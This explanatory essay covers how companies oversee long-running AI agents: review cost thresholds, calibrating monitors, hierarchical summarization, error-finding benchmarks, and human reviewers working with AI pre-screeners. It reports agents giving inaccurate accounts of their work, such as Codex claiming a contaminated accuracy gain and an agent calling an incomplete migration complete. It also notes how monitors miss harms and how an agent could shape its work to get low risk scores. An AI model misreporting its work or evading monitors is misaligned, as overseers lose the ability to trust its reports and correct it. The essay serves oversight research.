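Suppose a review costs $20 and an uncaught bad run costs $10,000. Reviewing all 1,009 flagged runs costs about $20,000 a day and prevents $90,000 of harm, so the company should do it even though more than 99% of the flags are false. Adding the language model in the cascade would save about $19,000 a day in reviews but miss another 0.9 bad runs a day. The savings exceed the added harm when a missed bad run costs $10,000. If it costs more than roughly $21,000, the company does better without the language model, even if the model is free to run.

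The same reasoning works for a single run. If a run has a probability $p$ of being bad, someone should review it when $pH > r$, or $p > r/H$. A run that can only damage a scratch folder might do $100 of harm, so it is worth reviewing only if it is more than 20% likely to be bad. For a run that could do $1 million of harm by deleting the only copy of a customer database, the threshold is 0.002%. This is below the base rate of 0.01%, so someone should review every such run, flagged or not, preferably before it deletes anything.

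Reversibility lowers $H$. If the company has a backup, it can repair a bad deletion in a few hours by restoring the data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* uses a scale that combines severity and reversibility, from 0 for a local change that anyone can undo, through 7 for deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. Such a scale helps reviewers decide what to read first, but it can't replace $H$ in the formula, because an action rated 10 might do thousands of times as much damage as one rated 7.

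Weights that look very different can reflect similar priorities. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats letting through one of an agent's most dangerous actions as 50 times worse than a false alarm. The Gemini team gives the false positive rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. But the team's weights apply to rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, these weights would treat each miss as about 1,000 times worse than a false alarm.

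This also depends on people agreeing about what is bad. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and each judged 125 actions by a coding agent. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the most cautious called 45 safe. The actions were mostly hard cases, so everyday work would probably produce less disagreement.

The formula also assumes that the company can hire as many reviewers as it needs. If it can't, it should rank cases by $pH$ per minute of reading and stop when the reviewers run out of time. In Turan's simulation, where reviewers get careless after a fixed number of cases, sending them 64% to 72% of actions was safer than sending everything. The fatigue curve was an assumption, so the simulation shows that there can be a limit to how many cases reviewers should get, but not where that limit is for real people.

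### Learning when to ask a person

A single threshold ignores the fact that people are better than the monitor at some cases and no better at others. Learning to defer trains a system to choose, for each case, between giving its own verdict and passing the case to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). In a simple version, the system defers when

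$$e_{\text{monitor}}\,H > e_{\text{person}}\,H + r$$

where each $e$ is the chance of a wrong verdict on that case. If the monitor is wrong about folder permissions 10% of the time and the engineer 2%, she should see those cases. If both are wrong 10% of the time about which records an analysis should drop, asking her adds cost and no accuracy.

Many of these systems learn from a fixed set of labelled cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies the harder situation in which the system learns as it works, verdicts arrive late, and the experts can take only so many cases at once. Deferring a case then causes more delay at some times of day than at others, because a case sent to a full queue holds up the rest. The system also gets human verdicts only on the cases it defers. If it wrongly clears every run with blank postcodes, nobody corrects it unless random audits include some of those runs.

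### Guarantees and changing agents

The engineer's threshold, just above the 90th of 99 nightly scores sorted from low to high, was an example of conformal prediction. Its guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the same scores are equally likely in any order. Tonight's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it exceeds the threshold at most 10% of the time. This holds for any monitor, however bad, because the guarantee only limits false alarms and doesn't ensure that the monitor catches harmful runs.

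Agents break this assumption whenever their behaviour changes, and the monitor itself can cause such a change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies controllers whose safety margins come from conformal thresholds. Updating the margins changes how the system acts, which changes the scores, so the old guarantee may no longer hold. Likewise, a blocked database agent will try routes it never took on the nights used for calibration. The company should therefore calibrate on runs with the monitor switched on, and check the calibration again after moving the threshold.

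*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) tested how a sudden change in data affects language models that label network traffic. It calibrated the models on one dataset, then applied the same thresholds to another. The method lists every label that remains plausible for an input, and that list should rarely be empty. On the second dataset, it was empty for at least 96% of inputs in all 12 tests.

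A failure that drastic is easy to notice. If the company's monitor flags 1% of runs for months and then 5% one morning, reviewers can tell that something has changed without labeling any runs. A steady rate is less informative, because a new agent could make mistakes that look ordinary to the monitor.

The usual fix is to recalibrate on recent runs, or to use an adaptive method that moves the threshold a little after each error. But the company has to find those errors first. Reviewers find false alarms when they review flagged runs, but with one bad run in 10,000, an audit of 300 unflagged runs a day would take months to find one miss.

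## How well does an AI model pre-screen a long record?

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each step can read 20 steps of a flagged run in ten minutes. That is 1% of a 2,000-step migration, so ten minutes is enough only if an AI model has already read the run and reduced what the reviewer has to read. The model can condense the record, for example into a one-page summary of the overnight run, or it can find the steps that matter and show them to the reviewer unchanged.

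Summarizing a record loses detail. The model might write that the agent copied the customer table through a temporary folder during the migration and fixed a permissions error on the way. That would be accurate, but a reviewer couldn't tell from it that the whole company can now open the folder. The model may also describe something that never happened, and the reviewer can't detect that without checking the record.

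If the model instead picks out steps for the reviewer to read, she sees the original command from step 900 and can judge it herself, but she misses the steps the model didn't pick. If the model leaves out step 1,600, where the folder becomes part of a backup on a shared drive, step 900 may look like a small, temporary fix.

### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic launched a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and the company needed a way to notice kinds of misuse it hadn't foreseen. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the method Anthropic adopted.

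The main example is a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, and a single click looks the same either way. A monitor that scores each interaction separately will give them all low scores, and the fraud only becomes visible when someone looks at the whole series.

The method has four stages:

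1. A model summarises each interaction, which is one request to Claude and its response. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots. The summary has a few hundred, and covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. This breaks down what the user does with Claude, analyses possible harms, and cites representative interactions.
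3. The model assigns a harm tier, using written definitions with examples. Its instructions also ask it to flag clearly harmful use that the definitions don't cover. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which weren't on the list.
4. A human reviewer reads the usage summary. If she agrees that it points to misuse, she opens the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's interactions.

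The citations let the reviewer check the model's claims against the original text. The random sample also matters, because the model might cite only interactions that fit a mistaken reading of the user.

Anthropic's Safeguards team tested the first stage by comparing summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions, which came from real users and from staff testing for misuse. Raters found 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge whether the interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. Both figures count summaries that received one of the top two grades on a four-point scale, so some may have had minor faults.

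How much the remaining errors matter depends on the kind of harm. If a usage summary draws on summaries of 300 interactions, about 12 of those will be seriously inaccurate and six will leave out something important. These errors hardly matter for spotting a click farm, because the other summaries describe the same clicking. Spotting the exposed customer table requires three details from three separate steps to all be kept in the summaries. If each detail has a 98% chance of being kept, all three are kept 94% of the time, but if each has a 70% chance, that falls to 34%.

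The lower figure may be closer to the truth for harms of this kind. The raters compared each summary with one interaction, and someone who reads only step 310 has no reason to object if the summary leaves out the folder's name, which becomes important 590 steps later.

Usage summaries are harder to validate because they make more abstract claims about broad patterns. A rater would have to read hundreds of interactions to decide whether "mostly tests websites" fairly describes a user. The team therefore checked these summaries while using them, through the fourth stage, and found them highly reliable in practice. They also measured the harm tiers' precision and detection rate against the reviewers' judgments, but reported no figures.

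This check mostly catches false accusations, because the reviewer opens the original interactions after she agrees that a summary points to misuse. If a summary makes a click farm look like website testing, she has no reason to open them. The worst misuse the team found outside deliberate tests was a limited amount of advertising spam, which is reassuring only if the summaries didn't hide anything worse.

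### An outside test on harmful tasks

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, a group outside Anthropic (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried hierarchical summarization on agents doing harmful tasks. They wrote 52 harmful computer tasks, such as turning off a firewall or falsifying a revenue figure in a company document, and added 52 harmful requests of the kind people make to chatbots, such as writing fake news. Nine models attempted the tasks in a sealed test environment, and four models served as monitors. A monitor judged the run after every step, and a single positive verdict labeled the whole task malicious.

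The monitors detected 77% of the harmful computer tasks on average. They detected about 94% of the chatbot-style requests, which usually produce a single answer that is easy to judge. A computer task involves several actions, each of which can look ordinary. For example, copying a folder of pictures might be part of a backup or a theft.

Hierarchical summarization improved detection of the malicious computer tasks by up to 13%. The reported results cover one agent and two monitors, and the newer monitor improved more. This supports Anthropic's method, but it is weak evidence about long records because the agents were limited to 15 steps and mostly finished within ten. Every task was also malicious, so a monitor that flagged everything would have detected 100%, and the test couldn't measure false alarms.

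In the same experiment, average detection fell from 77% to 65% when monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, but the drop may not be due only to the missing reasoning, because two other things changed. Those monitors also could not see the user's instruction, which often stated the harmful aim outright. The test without reasoning also left out tasks that the agent had refused immediately, since there were no actions to judge, and a refusal is a strong hint that a task is harmful.

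The refusals seem to explain much of the difference. Three of the nine agents refused at most 2% of the computer tasks, so both versions of the test covered nearly the same runs. For those agents, detection was 74% with the reasoning and instruction and 72% without them. For GPT-5, which refused more than half of the tasks, the figures were 73% and 55%. The tasks GPT-5 attempted were probably also less obviously harmful.

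The agent's reasoning can even mislead a monitor. In one run, the agent overloaded a computer's processor and then shut the machine down. A monitor given only the commands flagged this as malicious, but one also given the reasoning misclassified it as a legitimate stress test. The engineer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and review the cases where the verdicts differ.

### Finding the step that went wrong

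When a run has failed, the engineer wants to know where it first went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a test of this called Who&When. It has 184 failures from systems in which several agents work together. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and later steps adjusted to match. The decisive error in a failed run is then the earliest step whose correction would have saved it:

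$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

In the migration that lost 3,000 customers, the decisive error is the step where the agent chose to skip records without a postcode. That choice caused the row count check to fail hours later.

Three experts spent a combined 84 hours finding these steps by hand, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. GPT-4o's best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but its best method for finding the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time. Picking a step at random would have been right about 12% of the time, because many of the logs had ten steps or fewer.

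The longer logs, which ran from 5 to 130 steps, are more informative. The team compared three ways of reading them:

| How the model reads the log | Finds the exact step | Comes within five steps | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.4% | 43.1% | 17,106 |
| Choosing a half, then a half of that, and so on | 6.9% | 36.2% | 34,659 |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first mistake | 7.9% | 33.6% | 87,720 |

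Reading one step at a time was best at finding the exact step, but reading everything at once was best at getting close and used a fifth as many tokens. Getting close is more useful for pre-screening. If the model shows the engineer its chosen step with five more on either side, she can read all 11 in under six minutes, and 43% of the time the decisive error will be among them. That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, since 11 steps cover most of the shortest logs.

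The models also did better at spotting which problems were common. All three methods identified the agent that caused the most failures across the longer logs, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. A company that reviews thousands of migrations might learn that date conversion is its most frequent problem and fix that first.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the broader task of finding every error in a run and naming its type. Four people with software experience marked 841 errors in 148 runs where agents either researched questions or fixed software bugs, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each run. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the place and the type right for 18% of the errors in the research runs and 5% in the bug-fixing runs.

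A reviewer who has the right passage can see for herself what is wrong, so she doesn't need the model to name the type of error. On locating errors alone, the same model scored 55% and 24%. However, formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the errors, and many of them did little harm, so a full list of errors doesn't show a reviewer which ones matter. Nearly all the models scored zero on errors where the agent lost track of earlier context or instructions. A reader may only notice these by comparing steps that are far apart.

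The models in both tests are several generations old, so newer ones should do better. Researchers still use TRAIL. For example, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) tests a newer evaluation framework on it and notes that the bug-fixing runs are markedly longer and use more tools than the research runs.

### Choices that a user should check

Many of the steps that a reviewer needs to see aren't errors but choices that belong to the user, such as dropping incomplete records from an analysis. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to test whether models can find such choices in software work. It has three sets of 100 cases:

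- SpecGAP takes a software project with a detailed task document and deletes about five requirements from the document. The monitor has to find the rules that the code still follows but the document no longer mentions. One deleted rule covered how to score unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking of AI models.
- SilentSwap leaves the document alone and changes the code in five places. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers now accepts answers with a similar meaning. The monitor has to find all five changes.
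- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor reads the record up to just before the objection and has to identify the choice behind it. In one case, the agent was about to delete saved data during a cleanup, although the user needed to keep it.

SilentSwap also gives a reason to be cautious about certificates. The team kept only changes that passed the project's existing tests, so a certificate based on those tests would have approved all 500.

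The team also built the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which rearranges a record before the monitor reads it. Ordinary programs build the graph by fixed rules, without a language model, so this stage can't invent anything. For an agent's trajectory it works like this:

1. The program cuts the record into pieces of evidence. Each paragraph the agent wrote is one piece, and so is each tool call together with its result. Every piece keeps its original text and its place in the record.
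2. It groups the pieces into behaviours, which connect something the user asked for with the actions the agent took and what it reported back. It finds these connections through explicit links, such as matching identifiers and replies.
3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task, and connects tasks that follow or refer to each other.
4. It shows the monitor the behaviours task by task, with the original evidence attached.

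For code, the program instead groups the conditions, operations and results that belong together, and connects functions that call each other or pass data. The monitor then reads the parts that match the task document and their immediate neighbours.

The table covers eight models, and each cell shows a model's score without the graph, then with it. SF1 is an F1 score for finding the deleted requirements, with half marks for partial matches. LS measures how precisely the monitor located the five code changes. VPA gives one point for fully describing the choice the user objected to, half a point for identifying it but describing it incompletely, and zero otherwise.

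| Monitor | SpecGAP (SF1) | SilentSwap (LS) | FeedbackTrace (VPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
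| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

The graph helped in 22 of these 24 comparisons, most in locating changed code. But turning code into a graph isn't enough by itself. Seven of the eight models had lower SpecGAP scores with RepoGraph, an older method that connects functions to the places that use them, than with plain text.

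The best SpecGAP score was 0.558. If five requirements were deleted and the monitor's precision and detection rate were equal, it would ask five questions and earn credit for slightly fewer than three of the requirements. About two of the questions would be irrelevant, and about two of the missing requirements would stay hidden from the user.

GLM-5.3 had the best FeedbackTrace score, 0.518, which is the average of the 0.570 and 0.465 it received from two AI judges. These scores and the team's count of failures imply that the monitor fully captured the user's concern in 34 to 45 of the 100 sessions and partly captured it in about 25. In the other 31 to 41, it pointed to something else or got the issue wrong. The team had also told the monitor in its prompt that each session contained one such choice.

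In real use, the monitor first has to decide whether there is anything to report. The team tested this for three models by mixing 50 sessions that needed a warning with 50 that didn't. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions that needed a warning and 16% of those that didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged almost everything, with rates of 94% and 84%. If one session in ten needed a warning, 27% of GLM-5.3's flags would be correct, compared with 11% of Luna's. Without the graph, only 12% of GLM-5.3's flags would be correct, so the graph would save a reviewer a good deal of wasted reading. These rates are rough because each is based on 50 sessions.

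The scores probably understate what current models can do. Six of the eight monitors ran with reasoning switched off, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 ran with it set to low, which may partly explain why those two did so well. In the TRAIL tests, OpenAI's o3 got slightly better at naming errors with each increase in reasoning effort, and its F1 score rose from 0.264 at the lowest setting to 0.296 at the highest. On Who&When, however, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did worse than GPT-4o in three of four comparisons.

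FeedbackTrace is also easier than real pre-screening in one respect, because it contains only choices that a user noticed and objected to. If nobody at the company ever notices that the 3,000 customers without postcodes are missing, the benchmark can't include a case like this.

Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review routine for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks based on real problems. In one task, adding 80 examples to a classifier's training data raised its validation accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%. Eight of the examples were altered copies of validation records, so the gain wasn't trustworthy. Without the routine, Codex adopted the new data and reported an improvement. With it, Codex traced the examples to their source, told the user about the problem and kept the original version.

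In the other four tasks, too, Codex disclosed the main problem only when it used the routine. But Codex was reviewing its own work, and it did each task only once with the routine and once without. The routine also included written instructions to check things like where data came from, and these may explain more of the difference than the graph does.

### Longer records

Models do worse on longer records in all three benchmarks. In Who&When, every method's accuracy at finding the exact step fell to almost zero on the longest logs, which had only 93 to 130 steps. In TRAIL, the correlation between a record's length and a model's accuracy at locating errors was −0.38. The bug-fixing runs averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process all of them.

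AgentMonBench shows the same decline with newer models. Sun and colleagues sorted the FeedbackTrace sessions by length and averaged the results of three monitors. Without the graph, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions (median about 9,500 tokens) and 42% of the longest third (median about 86,000). With the graph, they did so in 53% of the longest third. Long sessions may also be harder for other reasons, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

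If each step of the migration takes 500 tokens, the overnight record is a million tokens long. That is longer than the average bug-fixing run in TRAIL, where the best model located 24% of the errors. The graph might help less here than in FeedbackTrace, because it groups actions by user request, and an overnight run may begin with a single request.

The engineer could instead have the model read one subgoal at a time, in 20 stretches of about 50,000 tokens each, but steps 310, 900 and 1,600 could then fall into three different stretches. To link them, the model could note every folder, permission and program that the agent changed in each stretch. A simple script could then match the entries, and the same temporary folder would appear three times.

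But better search can't fix every miss. Sun and colleagues traced the failures of three monitors that used the graph. In 74% to 81% of the failures on SpecGAP and all of those on FeedbackTrace, the monitor had already received the relevant evidence. A long input may still distract a model from evidence it has received, but some of these failures are probably failures of judgment. A model can read that the agent skipped 3,000 customers without postcodes and not mention it, because it can't tell from the record whether the company needs them. The engineer can probably tell if she sees that step.

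## Do people review better when an AI has screened the record first?

Suppose the pre-screening model picks out the step where the agent skipped 3,000 customers, but adds a note calling it a routine cleanup of incomplete records. The engineer might have asked who those customers were, but after reading the note she may move on to the next step. Finding out whether the note helps requires comparing the verdicts she reaches with it, the verdicts she reaches without it, and the model's own verdicts.

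Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, made this kind of comparison on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. At least three paid raters answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. Some raters worked alone, while others first saw three likely answers from a Claude Sonnet model, each with a short reason. Per 1,000 questions, the numbers of correct verdicts were:

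| | AI right (653 questions) | AI wrong (347 questions) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 653 | 0 | 653 |
| People alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People who saw the AI's answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

People who saw the AI's answers got 56 fewer questions right where the AI was wrong, which is the kind of case that makes a human reviewer useful. They got 48 more right where the AI was right, but this adds little because the AI alone would have got those right.

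Overall accuracy can hide this loss. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of cases, and people are right on a share $q_1$ of those and $q_0$ of the rest, then

$$\text{human accuracy} = a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0$$

and help can raise $q_1$ by enough to cover up a fall in $q_0$. This happened with a second kind of help, in which a Gemini model split each question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions Gemini got wrong it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On agent plans, people working alone recognised 89.7% of the dangerous ones, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. They also raised fewer false alarms about safe plans when they had help.

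Automation bias means following an automated recommendation over one's own correct judgment. Researchers were studying it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent it by hiding which of the three answers Sonnet ranked first, but this didn't help much. On one set of questions about lying models, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one.

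Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when tested alone but not when advising raters. Still, the result fits a 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, note the review's finding that people find it harder to add value when the AI is already better than they are.

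Arithmetic partly explains this. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 flags, and the engineer overrules it 15 times, five of them correctly. She fixes five errors and introduces ten, so together they are right on 85 flags. She improves on the AI only if more than half of her overrulings are correct, which is difficult when the AI is already right nine times in ten.

### Critics that find bugs and invent them

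Early experiments with AI help for reviewers looked more promising, partly because they measured how many flaws reviewers found, and finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to a more accurate verdict. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), paid labelers could use a model's critiques of answers when writing their own. They found more flaws with this help, and it had little effect on the time they took. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious. The labelers edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques that they used.

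Two years later, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that such critics caught more bugs than people paid to review code. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the critics also invented bugs. People working with a critic found about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer invented ones.

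The people in these teams therefore mainly reduced false alarms. This would help the engineer, since she could lose an hour to an invented bug in a migration. But the result is no reason to expect that she will catch problems the critic misses.

### Giving people the cases the AI is unsure about

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested a simple version of learning to defer on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, each either accurate or inaccurate. Their AI checker searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, as it was for 280 sentences (15%), people gave the verdict instead.

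The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 uncertain sentences, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters for those sentences and the AI for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, slightly better than the AI alone, with a fraction of the human work needed to rate every sentence.

The team then tried nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. Individual raters were 69.3% accurate without help, and only one kind of help clearly improved on that. It showed raters search results and quoted evidence, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, and raised their accuracy to 73.3%. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't fall where the AI was wrong.

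Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better where the AI was right, scoring 86%, but did worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Showing raters a verdict with a confidence score had the same drawback. Showing them two opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because they ignored the arguments. The combined system reached 91.3% when the team gave people the evidence and took a majority vote.

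As the raters gained experience, the evidence stopped making a significant difference. In a later round, unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. Dividing the sentences by confidence still worked, with a combined accuracy of 90.3%.

It has worked less well on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried it on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception, and accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination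 after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

Xu and colleagues also had a model split hard questions into parts and give people the parts it was unsure about. This raised human accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve it on questions about deception. For deception, the parts seem to have covered the topic of the conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. The engineer could have the same problem reviewing a migration if she gets 20 questions about tables and none about who can now read them.

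### People checking agents' work

These experiments mostly used short questions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft Research tested people on the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

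The team then compared three ways of presenting a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A cited summary linked each claim to a screenshot. A specification listed the task's requirements, ticked or unticked, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct:

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Average time per task |
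|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 8% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 17% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 0% | 8.7 minutes |

The tasks differed between displays, and each percentage covers at most 24 judgments, so the ranking is tentative. The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable and resembled what they would have done themselves. In a third study, the team built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they felt more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

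In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found the same overconfidence among 36 people working with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a bug that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 bugs. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

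In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the supplied tests, but it was often the wrong kind. For example, one program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the bug, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the bug and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

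A more accurate AI doesn't always save much of this time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The same paper mentions a survey of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. None of these experiments involves a run nearly as long as 2,000 steps overnight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also warns that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks.

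### Approving the fiftieth request

People also review agents during a run, by approving or refusing their requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention when judging a whole plan. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" when people gradually stop looking closely at what they approve. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests switched off.

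Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to see how closely people check approval requests. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Two well-known weaknesses probably contributed to the low refusal rate. People tend to miss rare targets, and each session had only one dangerous request among the ordinary ones. People also become less vigilant the longer they watch. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because a tester who has approved 50 harmless requests has both worked longer and seen fewer threats per request.

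Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that attention fades quickly. Participants fixed a hidden bug in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after an obvious failure, but in only one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so a larger study could easily find something different.

The Anthropic results also show that human approval would add little to the automatic check. The check let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

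The comparison probably makes the automatic check look better than it is. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic also gave no false alarm rate for this experiment, though it had earlier reported that the check flagged 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Approving requests all day also gives people little practice at the work itself. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need when the automation fails. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden bugs and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The engineer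 may therefore need to do some migrations herself to stay good at checking the agent's.

### How breast screening divides the reading

The best-measured use of AI to allocate human attention comes from medicine. In the MASAI trial, part of Sweden's breast screening programme, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9 while two read those scoring 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial tested the sorting and the highlighting together.

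Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading. Finding more cancers isn't always better, since some might never have caused harm. The final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), therefore count interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

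HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (roughly 82 women) and 1.76 in the control group (roughly 93). The 12% reduction could be due to chance, but the trial established that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse. Screening also caught a larger share of cancers in the AI group than in the control group, where it caught 73.8%. Both groups had a false positive rate of 1.5%, according to epocrates.

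So the AI group required much less reading, with no more false alarms and at least as many cancers caught. This may be partly because a radiologist still looked at every scan. The AI decided only whether a second radiologist would read it too, while a company with 100,000 agent runs a day wants the AI to decide whether anyone reviews a run at all.

Cancer screening is also easier than overseeing agents in other ways. Going by the control group's figures, about seven in 1,000 women had cancer, and that rate changes slowly, whereas an agent's failure rate can change suddenly with a new model. Missed cancers are usually found later, so researchers can count them, but the company may never learn that 3,000 customers are missing. Training could also teach an agent to change how its work looks so that the AI gives it a low risk score, which doesn't happen with tumours.

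### What to show the reviewer

The engineer still has to decide what she wants to see when she opens a flagged passage. The experiments suggest putting the evidence first and the AI's opinion last. For the missing customers, the screen might show:

1. **The requirement and the claim.** The company asked for every customer to be in the new database, and the agent reported that the copy was complete.
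2. **The original evidence.** This includes the command that skipped records, its output, and the two row counts, 250,000 and 247,000.
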